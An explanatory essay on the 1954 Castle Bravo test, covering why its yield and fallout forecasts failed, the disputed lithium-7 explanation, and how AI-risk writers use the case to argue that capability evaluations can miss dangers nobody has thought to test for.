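# Castle Bravo's underestimated yield and the capabilities that AI evaluations do not test for

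## Why is a 1954 bomb test cited in debates about AI testing?

Castle Bravo was an American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers at the Los Alamos laboratory expected its yield, the energy it would release, to be about 6 megatons, but it was about 15. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died, and the test became an international incident. The United States had already set off a building-sized thermonuclear device, Ivy Mike, in 1952, though Bravo is often mistaken for the first thermonuclear explosion.

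The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb calculated its yield from the reactions they thought mattered and, by the usual account, left out an important one. Writers on AI cite the test because people who check models for dangerous abilities could make a similar mistake. They test for the dangers they have thought of, so they could run every test and still miss a dangerous ability that they hadn't considered.

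All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but the number of neutrons can vary, and the variants are called isotopes. Lithium-6 has three neutrons and lithium-7 has four. Thermonuclear bombs get much of their power from fusion, in which light nuclei join to form a heavier one and release energy. When a neutron strikes a nucleus, the nucleus can often react in more than one way. Each way is called a reaction channel, and physicists have to measure or estimate how likely it is. According to the usual explanation of Bravo, the designers treated lithium-7 as inert and so missed a channel.

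### Wrong values and missing pathways

Suppose a household predicts its water bill by estimating how many litres the shower, the washing machine and the taps each use, then adding them up. If the shower uses twelve litres a minute and the household assumed eight, that is a parameter error, a wrong value for something the estimate includes. If a pipe under the garden leaks, the leak is an unmodelled pathway, a route to the outcome that the forecast leaves out. The leak still counts as unmodelled if the household knows about the pipe but enters its leakage as zero.

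The two errors need different fixes. A stopwatch and a bucket will correct the figure for the shower, but measuring every tap in the house that way would produce a very precise estimate that still missed the leak. A margin of error does not help much either if it is based on the household's doubts about the shower.

Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the expected 6. That difference proves that the forecast was badly wrong, but establishing why takes separate evidence.

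### What AI evaluators test

The AI side of the comparison concerns capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes evaluations as structured tests of a model's capabilities "in a given domain". The domain might be biology or computer security.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno says a capability counts as dangerous only if it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. The evaluator has to measure how much closer the capability brings a particular actor to "a specified harmful outcome", so somebody must name the harm, the actor and the path before anyone can measure anything. Evaluators call this description a threat model, and they choose their tests to fit the threat models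 they have. It is hard to see how they could do otherwise, since a test with no particular harm in view has no obvious pass mark. As with Bravo, though, this approach can miss a danger that nobody thought to specify.

### Who cites Bravo, and for what

The earliest relevant paper to cite Castle Bravo, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), is not about AI. It examines reports that assign a tiny probability to a catastrophe, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case. Such a probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance that the argument is flawed can be much larger than the probability itself.

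They divide a risk assessment into its theory, its model and its calculations to sort the possible flaws. For the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model applies it to bodies with particular positions, velocities and masses, and the calculations produce a number. An analyst can get a mass wrong, which is a parameter error, or make the model too narrow, for instance by leaving out another planet whose pull makes a difference.

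Bravo is their example of a model that was too narrow. The Los Alamos designers, on this telling, understood the relevant theory and neglected one of the particles involved. Ord and colleagues set this beside Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which went wrong because it took no account of heat from radioactivity. Nobody knew of radioactive decay when Kelvin made the estimate, so they class that as a failure of theory. The designers of Bravo, by contrast, could in principle have done better with the physics they had. (The paper describes the neglected process as the decay of lithium-7. That is a slip, since lithium-7 is stable; the reaction in question needs a neutron to strike it.)

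People who cite the case value it because serious people in a hard science made the mistake, even though they knew the stakes were high. One example cannot show how often experts fail in this way, but it does show that expertise and high stakes do not always prevent such mistakes.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI written with AI among the technologies in mind, uses Bravo as evidence about an earlier calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. His group did further calculations and satisfied itself that this could not happen. Ord is less convinced. He argues that the chance of a major error should be under 1 per cent when the danger is that large, and the Bravo scientists made a major error even though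 they had worked longer and knew more about thermonuclear reactions. Wartime secrecy had also kept outside reviewers from checking the 1942 calculation, and the physicists who did it had reasons to want the bomb to go ahead. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to argue against proceeding and a separate group to analyse the problem independently.

The comparison between Bravo and the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere is open to an objection, because the two calculations had different aims. The yield forecasters wanted a best estimate, which can be too high or too low. The people who studied ignition wanted to rule it out, and when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946, they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. An error that ruins a best estimate may not invalidate a cautious bound. But this kind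 of caution protects less against reactions that nobody has considered than against wrong values for the reactions under study, and the three men acknowledged in their report a distant possibility that the air might burn in some other, less simple way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Bravo to qualify a success story about the first nuclear reactor. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, one of the book's online resources, describes the reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942 under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of Chicago. It had hardly any of the safety equipment that a modern reader would expect. But Fermi had a theory, and he announced beforehand which withdrawal of the control rod would make the radioactivity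 climb without levelling off. It climbed as he predicted, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes to about 16,000 times its starting level, and then he shut the reactor down.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's understanding of the chain reaction kept the Chicago experiment safe, and that inspectors would have added little. But they grant that Fermi could have been wrong. Some unknown effect might have appeared as the reaction grew, and sped it up faster than a person could respond. Their example is lithium-7 at Castle Bravo. Fermi ran some risk of meeting an unknown phenomenon even with an excellent theory, and they argue that the risk is greater for AI developers, who understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood a chain reaction.

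*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) named the comparison the "Castle Bravo problem". The essay is the text of a talk about the risks of artificial superintelligence, given at the Astera Institute, a research organisation. Michael Nielsen uses the term for "dangerous capabilities, latent in nature" that people understand too late, and his other examples are asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs. The capabilities belong to physical matter or living organisms, whether or not a computer is involved, though an AI evaluator could easily take the phrase to mean the capabilities of AI systems. AI is relevant because a superintelligent system might uncover such things ten or a hundred times faster than human scientists have, perhaps including some that are cheap to make and very hard to defend against.

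For that reason, Nielsen has limited confidence in making AI systems themselves safe, and compares the attempt to making matches that are safe for fire. Societies control fire mostly by other means, such as building materials, codes and alarms. On this view, capability evaluations could still be useful, for instance to measure how good a model is at biology, but they could not test for a weapon whose principle nobody has yet discovered.

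### Three claims from one explosion

These writers draw different conclusions from the same event. Ord and colleagues argue that a careful expert can leave out something that the available theory would have allowed for. A second team might catch that kind of mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the limits of theory, which a second team with the same theory would also face. They want AI developers to work out the science before going further. Nielsen argues that the world may contain dangers that neither good forecasting nor a well-behaved AI would remove, and the remedy for those is to build up society's defences.

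None of them applies Bravo to capability evaluations in particular. Some online remarks come closer, likening the test to a small change in an AI model's design that unexpectedly produces a superintelligence. That worry concerns the size of a jump in ability and leaves open which abilities evaluators should test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reaches a conclusion that fits the comparison well. Building on an analysis of the assumptions behind evaluation frameworks, it argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities or reliably forecast those of future models, and so should not be the main way of ensuring safety.

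The application to AI testing extends the published arguments, and the 2008 version extends most naturally. A yield forecast depended on the designers' list of reactions. A finding that a model is safe to release, to the extent that it rests on capability evaluations, depends on the evaluators' list of threat models. In both cases, someone can do every step on the list correctly and still reach the wrong answer. This comparison does not establish whether that is what happened in 1954.

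All of these uses rest on the lithium-7 explanation, but Bates and Chadwick (2024) state in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that it is false. The accounts also differ from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the designers did not know lithium-7 could do anything useful, while Ord writes that they assumed it would not contribute, which leaves open that they knew it could react. The predicted yield is 4 to 8 megatons in the 2008 paper, 5 in Ord's report and 6 in Nielsen's essay.

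The writers' arguments depend on the explanation to different degrees. Ord's doubts about the ignition calculation require little more than that excellent scientists got an important number badly wrong. In the 2008 paper, Bravo can illustrate a model that was too narrow only if the scientists erred by leaving something out. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an effect that was unknown at the time, which is the most demanding reading of the evidence. Nielsen could drop Bravo and keep asbestos and CFCs as examples, though he would need a new name for the problem. His essay originally blamed square windows for the crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After a reader pointed out that this was a myth, Nielsen added a correction in March 2026, but the passage on lithium-7 has no such note.

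## What yield was predicted for Castle Bravo, and how unexpected was the result?

Bravo opened Operation Castle, a series of tests that the United States held in the Marshall Islands in the spring of 1954. According to *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982), a history prepared for the Defense Department, the series was meant to try out high-yield thermonuclear devices. Los Alamos designed most of the devices, and a newer laboratory at Livermore, California, designed the rest. Joint Task Force Seven, a military organisation that included many civilian scientists, ran the tests. Its operation plan listed seven shots and kept the predicted yields in a separate scientific annex.

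The device was an experiment rather than a weapon in the military sense. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the test and its fallout, says it was meant to provide the basic data that designers needed for practicable high-yield devices. Bravo carried more instruments than any other shot in the series because the scientists wanted to find out whether the device worked as they expected.

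The planners already took large explosions seriously. Ivy Mike had released 10.4 megatons in 1952 and destroyed the island it stood on in Enewetak Atoll. General Percy Clarkson, who commanded the task force, recalls in *History of Operation Castle* (1954) that the planners feared several more shots of that kind at Enewetak would endanger the base there, so they moved the largest ones to Bikini, 180 nautical miles to the east.

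### The forecast

The task force's probable yield for Bravo was 6 megatons, with a presumed range of 4 to 8. J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, speculated that the device might "go big", with a yield as much as 20 per cent above the calculated figure. That would have been a little over 7 megatons, still inside the range.

Later accounts give slightly different figures for the predicted yield, all within 4 to 8 megatons. The highest is 6 to 7 megatons, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, a short anniversary note.

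The task force fired Bravo at 6.45 a.m. on 1 March. The explosion released 15 megatons, nearly twice the top of the predicted range.

### Was it a complete surprise?

Kunkle and Ristvet accept that the yield was far above the best estimate, but they dispute what they call the legend that this came as a complete surprise to the designers and the task force. The surprise is a feature of popular accounts such as Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, which describes the scientists as "shocked".

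The evidence is a radiotelegram from Bravo's designers at Los Alamos. The task force's scientific staff had asked Los Alamos for the largest yield Bravo could produce, as well as the most likely one. On 18 February 1954, eleven days before the shot, the designers sent their answer to Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, and William Ogle, who commanded its scientific group. Their upper limit was about as large as Bravo's actual yield, and they described it as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The same message gave their final figure for the most probable yield, which was much lower.

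Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, and Ristvet at the defence agency that published their history, so both had some institutional reason to show that the people in charge had been careful. But their case rests on a message dated before the test, which is better evidence than anyone's memory afterwards of being surprised. Later accounts presumably left the message out because people planned and worked with the probable yield every day, while the upper limit arrived late, in answer to a question from the people responsible for safety.

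Los Alamos also received a warning of high yields from outside the laboratory. During the operation, Edward Teller, by then at Livermore, argued that the yield of a Castle device might be well above the Los Alamos estimate. (Censors have cut his reasoning and his figure from the declassified record, so it is uncertain how closely he anticipated Bravo.) Graves conceded a slight possibility that Teller was right, but the Los Alamos staff stood by their numbers. Teller had made the same prediction about Ivy Mike, and the Los Alamos estimate had held up. That experience probably made the staff more inclined to discount his new warning, which was a mistake, at least as far as their best estimate was concerned.

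### One figure for people and another for equipment

Throughout Castle, the task force's policy was to base the protection of people on the designers' estimate of the maximum possible yield, and the protection of what it called "things" on their estimate of the most probable yield.

People follow similar rules in everyday life. A family might drive across a flooded ford only if the car could cope with the deepest water they thought possible, but store their garden chairs with an average winter in mind, because losing the chairs now and then costs less than building for the worst case every time. At Bikini, protecting every camp and instrument against 15 megatons would have required heavier construction or greater distances, and an instrument too far from the explosion may measure nothing useful.

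Ogle went further than the policy required. In December 1953 he was still pressing Los Alamos for an official statement of the yield. While he waited, he told his staff to base aircraft distances and other measures to protect people on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his respect for the uncertainty may have prevented immediate deaths in the explosion.

The Defense Department's report on the military experiments, *Operation Castle* (Coleman, 1959), complicates this account. It puts the actual yield about 25 per cent above the figure that planners used to position the aircraft in one group of experiments. That yield was 15 megatons, so they must have positioned those aircraft for about 12, which is below both Ogle's limit and the designers' limit. These aircraft flew near the explosion on purpose so that the military could measure its effects on them,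 and the planners may have accepted a smaller margin for them than for everyone else. Or a different figure may have replaced Ogle's instruction between December and March. The two histories do not show which explanation is correct.

The planners positioned a B-36 bomber in the experiments for a yield of 12 megatons, twice the best estimate of 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the bomber needed new bomb-bay doors, a new radar housing and new panels in some of its observation windows. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 15-megaton explosion produces that pressure about 8 per cent further away than one of 12 megatons, and about 36 per cent further away than one of 6. Had the planners positioned the bomber for 6 megatons, it would have met a considerably stronger blast.

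Blast damage from Castle Bravo reached further than the planners expected, and a fire after the explosion destroyed equipment belonging to two of the military's research projects on Eneman, an island on the far side of the lagoon. The military added a project to the programme to document the damage to its own shore buildings.

Staff had expected to return to their camps on the islands of Eneman and Eneu after the shot, but because of contamination they lived and worked on ships instead. Martin and Rowland note that the planners had considered this possible but never probable. The designers had viewed the upper limit of the predicted yield in much the same way, and the policy was to plan camps and instruments for what was probable.

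The rule worked roughly as intended for the blast's immediate effects on the task force. Fallout on islanders and fishermen is a separate matter because it depended on more than the yield.

### The other Castle shots

Bravo was one of six shots, and the forecasts for most of the others were also poor. The table gives yields in megatons. The measured yields come from Martin and Rowland, and the revised estimates are those the task force adopted after Bravo.

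| Shot | Date in 1954 | First estimate | Revised estimate | Measured yield | Measured yield divided by first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 1 March | 6 | none | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 27 March | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Koon | 7 April | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | 26 April | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee | 5 May | 8, for a device never fired | 9.5 | 13.5 | not comparable |
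| Nectar | 14 May | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

Romeo exceeded its first estimate by a larger factor than Bravo did. It is much less famous, partly because the task force had been warned by then and had doubled its estimate to 8 megatons, though Romeo exceeded that too.

Koon, a Livermore device, instead produced only about a ninth of the yield first expected and an even smaller fraction of the revised figure, so its forecast was proportionally the worst of the series. Coleman reports that a concrete structure built to measure the force of the blast received only about a tenth of what the experimenters had predicted. Even so, this near-failure was about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and it destroyed what remained of the camp on Eneman.

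People remember Bravo and forget Koon because an explosion that is smaller than predicted rarely hurts anyone. The whole series suggests that forecasters could not yet predict the yields of new devices well in either direction. Bravo alone is slightly misleading because it suggests that they guess too low by leaving things out. Still, every large error in a Los Alamos forecast was an underestimate, and four shots that all exceeded their forecasts look more like the effect of a shared cause than like scatter.

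At least four of the six results fell outside even the range that the forecasters first gave for the device. Besides Bravo, these were Romeo (presumed range 1.5 to 7 megatons), Koon (0.3 to 2.5), and the device that replaced the original Yankee (7.5 to 11.5). The forecasters set that last range after they had seen Bravo's result.

How bad four misses in six is depends on how likely the forecasters meant each range to be to contain the result. If they meant a 90% chance, and the errors were independent, four or more misses would happen in about one in 800 such series. If they meant a 50% chance, four misses would be unremarkable. The errors were probably not independent, since the same laboratory designed most of the devices, and a shared mistake would make several misses together much more likely. But a shared mistake would also mean that the forecasters had been overconfident about something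 that affected all of their ranges.

Graves and Ogle did change their behaviour after Bravo. Its success had made the original Yankee device obsolete, and they cancelled that test even though the device was assembled and on site. Graves told his superiors that it might well have been the highest-yield device the United States had ever tested, and that the expected benefit did not justify such an explosion. The official estimate was 8 megatons, which he evidently no longer trusted. The task force later cancelled another shot because Koon's failure had shown that its device would not work as intended.

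### What kind of surprise it was

Bravo's yield was far above the best estimate and well outside the range that the task force presumed, but it was about the largest that the designers had thought possible. How much it surprised people therefore depended on which number they had been working with. Ogle had allowed for something worse, while the scientists who had placed instruments on Eneman had good reason to be astonished.

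The telegram is a stronger defence of the safety planning than of the forecast. The designers described the upper limit as "not expected", which could mean a one in ten chance or a one in ten thousand chance. If they thought 15 megatons extremely unlikely, getting it on the first attempt is strong evidence that something was wrong with their calculation, even though the result stayed within the limit.

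The limit also does not prove that the designers foresaw how the device would reach 15 megatons. A generous limit could happen to cover the yield from a reaction they had not modelled. The telegram cannot show whether they left out a reaction, or which one, because that is a question about their physics.

Bravo shows that experts can be badly wrong about their central estimate, but the claim that nobody involved thought such a yield possible is false. The case is weaker support for Ord's argument about the 1942 ignition calculation, because the closest equivalent to that calculation at Bikini was the designers' upper limit, which roughly held. A single result at the very edge of the limit is weak evidence that such limits are reliable, but it does not count against them in the way that the error in the best estimate seems to.

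## Did lithium-7 cause the underestimate?

The usual explanation is that the designers expected lithium-6 to supply tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. Both isotopes do produce tritium when a neutron splits them, though lithium-7 requires a fast neutron. On this account, the device had more fuel than the designers had allowed for, so the yield rose. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, writes that the designers assumed only one of the two isotopes would react, "but they were wrong".

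Bates and Chadwick, who work at the laboratory that designed the device, reject this explanation. Their paper is mostly a history of how physicists measured lithium and discusses Bravo only in its last few paragraphs.

### Where the explanation came from

Bates and Chadwick found the lithium-7 story in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular books, so journalists did not invent it. One of those books, Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, *Dark Sun*, quotes Harold Agnew, who worked at Los Alamos in 1954 and directed the laboratory in the 1970s.

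Rhodes interviewed Agnew in May 1994, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published the transcript as *Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*. Agnew blamed a group under the physicist Louis Rosen, which had studied lithium by looking for particle tracks in photographic emulsion. He said that the technique could not detect low-energy reactions and that the group "missed it entirely".

Agnew was a well-placed witness but not an ideal one. He had run the project for a different Castle device, and forty years later he could not remember the names of the shots and asked whether Bravo had yielded fifteen megatons or ten. The story was also useful to him, because officials in Washington had asked him why weapons money was paying for basic science, and the missed reaction was a good answer.

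Benjamin Diven led the project to build the Bravo device. In *Interview with Benjamin Clinton Diven, April 12, 2005* (Diven, 2005), he said that the laboratory's Physics Division had "missed an important reaction" and that this, "along with other factors", doubled the yield. Most retellings leave out the other factors. Diven got the device's specifications from the theorists and did not calculate the yield himself.

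Agnew and Diven describe different reactions. In Agnew's version, one neutron strikes lithium-7 and two come out, leaving lithium-6, which then reacts in the usual way. In Diven's, the neutron escapes and leaves behind a nucleus with so much energy that it breaks into tritium and helium. Bates and Chadwick discuss Diven's reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which asks whether the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider could be flawed in the same way, gives Agnew's version, and Brookings credits lithium-6 instead of lithium-7. The disagreement suggests that the people telling the story were passing on a conclusion without the calculation that would support it. It does not prove the story false, because people often garble technical details.

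Some official accounts omit this explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet do not mention lithium when they discuss the unexpected yield, and the anniversary note from Los Alamos National Laboratory says only that the device used a new kind of fuel and that scientists miscalculated. Authors writing for the public may have had security reasons to be vague, so the omission is only weak evidence against the explanation.

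### What physicists knew about lithium-7

A reaction's cross section, which measures how likely it is, can change enormously with the energy of the neutron. The wartime measurements of lithium at Los Alamos used fairly slow neutrons, with which only lithium-6 produces tritium. With the much faster neutrons that fusion releases, lithium-7 is about ten times as likely as lithium-6 to produce it. Someone who generalised from the early measurements could easily have taken lithium-7 to be inert.

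Few laboratories had a source of such fast neutrons, and physicists took little interest in how lithium responded to them until 1953. But Bates and Chadwick think the reaction should not have been a surprise. Published work, including a 1952 survey of the energy levels of light nuclei, had already established that a lithium-7 nucleus with enough extra energy breaks up and gives off tritium, and a fast neutron can supply that energy.

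A Los Alamos physicist named Frye published the first reported observation of lithium-7 producing tritium on 1 March 1954, the day of the Bravo test. Frye must have made the measurement before the test, but Bates and Chadwick do not say whether the designers knew about it, or how they interpreted it if they did.

Frye's figure was about a seventh of the value accepted today. By July, another Los Alamos physicist, Thomas, had produced an estimate more than six times as large and very close to the modern value. Frye's figure was less wrong than this difference suggests, because Frye had measured only one of the ways the reaction produces tritium, while Thomas estimated the total. Later that year a colleague, Wyman, confirmed Thomas's estimate by exposing lithium to neutrons, extracting the tritium and counting its radioactive decays.

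Thomas worked mostly from existing data, so the laboratory could probably have closed the gap before the test if someone had thought it urgent. Diven's recollection fits this. When his interviewer asked whether anyone could have caught the reaction in time, Diven replied that people found it very quickly once they suspected something unknown was going on. He added that this did not make it easy to find. The people who measured lithium reactions had not measured that one.

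Agnew's criticism of Rosen's group looks too harsh. In January 1953 Rosen and a colleague had published a method that compares the neutrons from a source with and without a sphere of the material being studied around it. Bates and Chadwick call the method highly reliable and say that much of what physicists learned about lithium-7 in the following years came from it.

### What the modern calculations found

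After the test, physicists at Los Alamos looked for a missing reaction and found one. It was large and would have raised the yield, so they understandably took it for the cause. But this gap in the designers' knowledge could still have had little effect on their forecast. Including the reaction in a calculation would show how much it changes the predicted yield.

Suppose the household from the water-bill example discovers that the pipe under its garden leaks six times as fast as it had assumed. Whether this explains a surprising bill depends on how much of the household's water goes through the leak. If nearly all of it goes through the shower and the washing machine, the household still has to find another explanation.

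Los Alamos has now simulated the Bravo explosion with its modern computer codes. Bates and Chadwick report that lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to the yield. If that is right, leaving them out cannot have lowered the forecast very much. Bates and Chadwick agree that the calculations of the early 1950s treated lithium-7 very crudely, but they deny that this explains an underestimate by a factor of two.

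The result contradicted what they call the "folklore" of the subject, so they asked colleagues at Livermore to check it independently. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's own codes on the same problem and got similar results.

That leaves the underestimate unexplained. Bates and Chadwick speculate that other parts of the calculation were at fault, perhaps the equations of state, which give the pressure of a material at a particular density and temperature. Weapons research was moving fast in the mid-1950s, and few documents survive to explain how the laboratory accounted for the discrepancy at the time. Bates and Chadwick write that the real reason "may never be fully understood".

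Diven's memories make it easy to believe that there was a fault elsewhere in the calculation. His team had less than a year to build the device and had to start before the theorists had finished. Diven recalls tracking down Carson Mark, who was hiding from colleagues demanding numbers, and having to refuse when the theorists wanted time for one more calculation. Work done under that pressure could have contained several mistakes, with lithium-7 being only the one that somebody identified.

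### How strong is the evidence?

The two laboratories used separate codes, and both have decades of experience with this kind of problem. Los Alamos also had no obvious motive to reach this answer, which contradicts its internal documents and replaces a simple explanation with an admission that the cause is unknown.

Another reason to take the calculations seriously is that Bravo was unusually well recorded. The physicist Stirling Colgate designed instruments to follow the reactions as they happened. According to *Biographical Memoir of Stirling Colgate* (Arnett, Baym and Cooper, 2020), he first asked the theorists what measurements would explain a yield far *below* the prediction. Then, a week before the shot, he saw photographs of a Nevada test in which glowing jets ran along the guy wires ahead of the fireball. Nobody could explain them convincingly. He estimated that a similar jet along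 the steel pipes at Bikini could hit the recording bunker with the energy of one or two thousand tons of TNT, and recommended piling 100,000 tons of coral sand against the bunker. The explosion removed most of the sand and left one of the doors ajar, but the data survived.

For years afterwards, scientists used the measured rate of the thermonuclear reactions as a benchmark for their simulations. They could test a code against the course of the explosion as well as its final yield. Bates and Chadwick do not say whether they compared their calculations with these measurements. Even a good match would not be conclusive, since errors in a simulation can cancel each other out.

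The main weakness is that outsiders cannot check the work. The open paper gives its conclusion about Bravo but cites a Los Alamos report that is not public for the calculation. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) lists a paper on the lithium-7 puzzle by Bates, Chadwick and three colleagues, and Rambo's "An Investigation of the Bravo Surprise". Both are in the laboratory's classified journal, which is open only to readers with permission and a security clearance.

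So an outside physicist cannot examine the assumptions or find out how large a contribution "not very significantly" describes. The contribution might be too small to notice, or large enough to make Diven partly right, with lithium-7 as a minor cause among several.

The Livermore check is also less independent than it sounds. Rambo used different codes, but he ran them at the request of colleagues who already had their own result and may have told Livermore's staff about it. Both teams may also have relied on the same nuclear data and device description. Their agreement makes a fault in one laboratory's software unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an error in anything they shared.

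Nobody seems to have published a challenge to the finding or a reproduction of it since 2024. The lack of a challenge is only weak evidence in its favour, because most of the people able to repeat the calculation presumably work at the same two laboratories or would need their permission to publish.

The other Castle shots do not settle whether lithium-7 was the cause either, because an error in the calculation method could have made several forecasts too low, just as leaving out a reaction could have.

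The new finding still deserves more confidence than the lithium-7 explanation. It rests on calculations at two laboratories, while the best-known evidence for the older explanation is what two men remembered decades later, and neither had calculated the yield. The internal documents might contain stronger evidence, but Bates and Chadwick cite them only as examples of the belief. Nobody seems to have published a calculation in which lithium-7 accounts for the difference between the predicted and actual yields.

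### What remains of the lithium-7 story

People at Los Alamos did badly underestimate a reaction channel. They had barely studied it before the test, though they could have expected it from published work, and they had no good figure for it until July. It is less certain that the designers left it out entirely, because a "very crude" treatment may still have given it a value above zero. But the claim that this gap is known to have caused the surprise no longer holds. The best available evidence is that it did not, or that it played at most a small part.

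Errors in the equations of state are only a suspected cause of the underestimate. If they were the cause, the designers made a parameter error, and a longer list of reactions would have done little to improve the forecast. The cause could also be some other process that the designers left out, so Bravo is not yet a confirmed example of either a parameter error or an omission.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had good reason to believe the lithium-7 story in 2008, but anyone who repeats their example now should say that scientists at the laboratory responsible for the forecast dispute it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote after that finding appeared. Their argument also depends on the lithium-7 reaction having been unknown, but Frye had already observed it.

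Lithium-7 still illustrates how a capable laboratory can overlook something. The early measurements stopped at energies where the isotope produces no tritium, and for years nobody had a strong reason to measure at higher energies. But the claim that such omissions lead to disastrous forecasts needs a different example.

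## Why did the fallout forecast fail?

The task force also wrongly predicted where Bravo's fallout would land. The cause of this error is much better established: the forecasters left out most of the cloud.

Fallout is radioactive dust. When a bomb explodes at ground level, the fireball sucks up pulverised soil or coral, radioactive material from the bomb coats the particles, and the wind carries them as they fall. The forecasters expected heavy fallout around Bikini but no harmful amount on any inhabited atoll. But within five hours of the explosion, potentially lethal fallout began to land on the northern islands of Rongelap, 110 miles away.

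### How the forecast worked

To predict where a particle will land, a forecaster needs to know where it starts, how fast it falls and which way the wind blows at each height on the way down. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the task force got wind measurements from ships, weather stations and aircraft, used a standard falling speed of 5,000 feet an hour, and assumed that the particles started in a column of debris 15 miles wide, rising from the shot site to the bottom of the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet.

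The forecasters knew that the mushroom cloud would rise into the stratosphere, to almost 100,000 feet at the expected yield, but they thought the debris there would stay up until it was harmless. The lower atmosphere churns because warm air rises through the colder air above it. The stratosphere gets warmer with height, so its air mixes far less, and fine dust can remain there for months, as it did after Krakatoa erupted in 1883. Radioactivity fades with time, so debris that came down late would be weak as well as widely scattered.

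Some officers wanted to rely on this theory completely. In March 1953 Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, proposed giving less weight to whether the high winds would blow the cloud away from inhabited islands. The task force kept the wind requirement because nobody had definite proof that the stratosphere trapped debris. Even without trapping, debris would take more than 12 hours to fall from the stratosphere at the standard speed, and the forecasters thought it would no longer be dangerous by then, so they left it out of the calculation.

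The forecasters knew about this pathway but counted its effect as zero. People usually associate this kind of modelling error with lithium-7.

### The test that seemed to confirm it

Most of the evidence for trapping came from the Ivy Mike test of 1952. Nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave, so the planners took all their staff off Enewetak Atoll and kept the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, on a ship for three days. Afterwards, monitors found no contamination on Ujelang and only traces elsewhere.

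However, they could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris. The rest might have been in the stratosphere or fallen into the sea where nobody was measuring. Wellerstein writes that the wind carried most of the fallout north over open water, while the monitors mapped only the small part that went south. The islands would have been clean under either explanation, so the readings did not favour one over the other.

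A few people saw the problem before Bravo. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. In December, scientists at a meeting of Project Sunshine, a study of radioactive strontium in the environment, concluded that if Mike's debris had fallen out, no existing measurement could have detected it.

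By then the planners of Castle had already drawn the opposite lesson. One of their 1953 documents refers to the "apparent unrealism" of the health hazards that people had feared from Mike. Budgets were also tight, and they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders.

A test is evidence that a danger is absent only if its measurements would have detected the danger. Mike's monitors would have recorded much the same thing whether the debris was high in the stratosphere or on the sea bed. The planners gave up a precaution even though they had learned very little about fallout from large explosions.

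### Three safety margins

The forecasters knew that they had little data on large explosions at ground level, so they added three margins that they had not used for smaller tests:

- They counted fallout for 12 hours after the shot instead of 6.
- They included particles as small as 70 micrometres across, about the width of a human hair, instead of stopping at 100. This doubled the area of the predicted danger zone.
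- They widened the zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10, to allow for debris spreading sideways.

All three margins applied to debris from the 15-mile column, but the fallout on the atolls came from the head of the cloud. The fireball had carried up millions of tons of coral. Ten minutes after the shot, the head was 75 miles across and still growing, and debris was already dropping from its underside. The task force's commanders later estimated that the source was about 100 miles wide. Samples from Rongelap contained grains up to 500 micrometres across, much too heavy to stay in the air as volcanic dust does.

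The winds measured shortly before the shot put the path of the heaviest fallout about 45 miles from Rongelap. Debris from a column 15 miles wide would have missed the atoll, but a cloud 100 miles wide extends 50 miles on either side of its centre, which is wide enough to reach it.

The longer period did not help because a particle falling at 5,000 feet an hour covers 60,000 feet in 12 hours. The stratosphere begins at roughly that height, so the forecast covered debris from the whole column but none of the missing debris above it. Including smaller particles added dust that falls slowly and drifts far, but the atolls received coarse grains that fell fast. The forecast included coarse grains only if they started inside the column. Widening the angle by 5 degrees moved the edge of the zone by about 10 miles at Rongelap's distance, and Rongelap Island was about 40 miles outside the zone.

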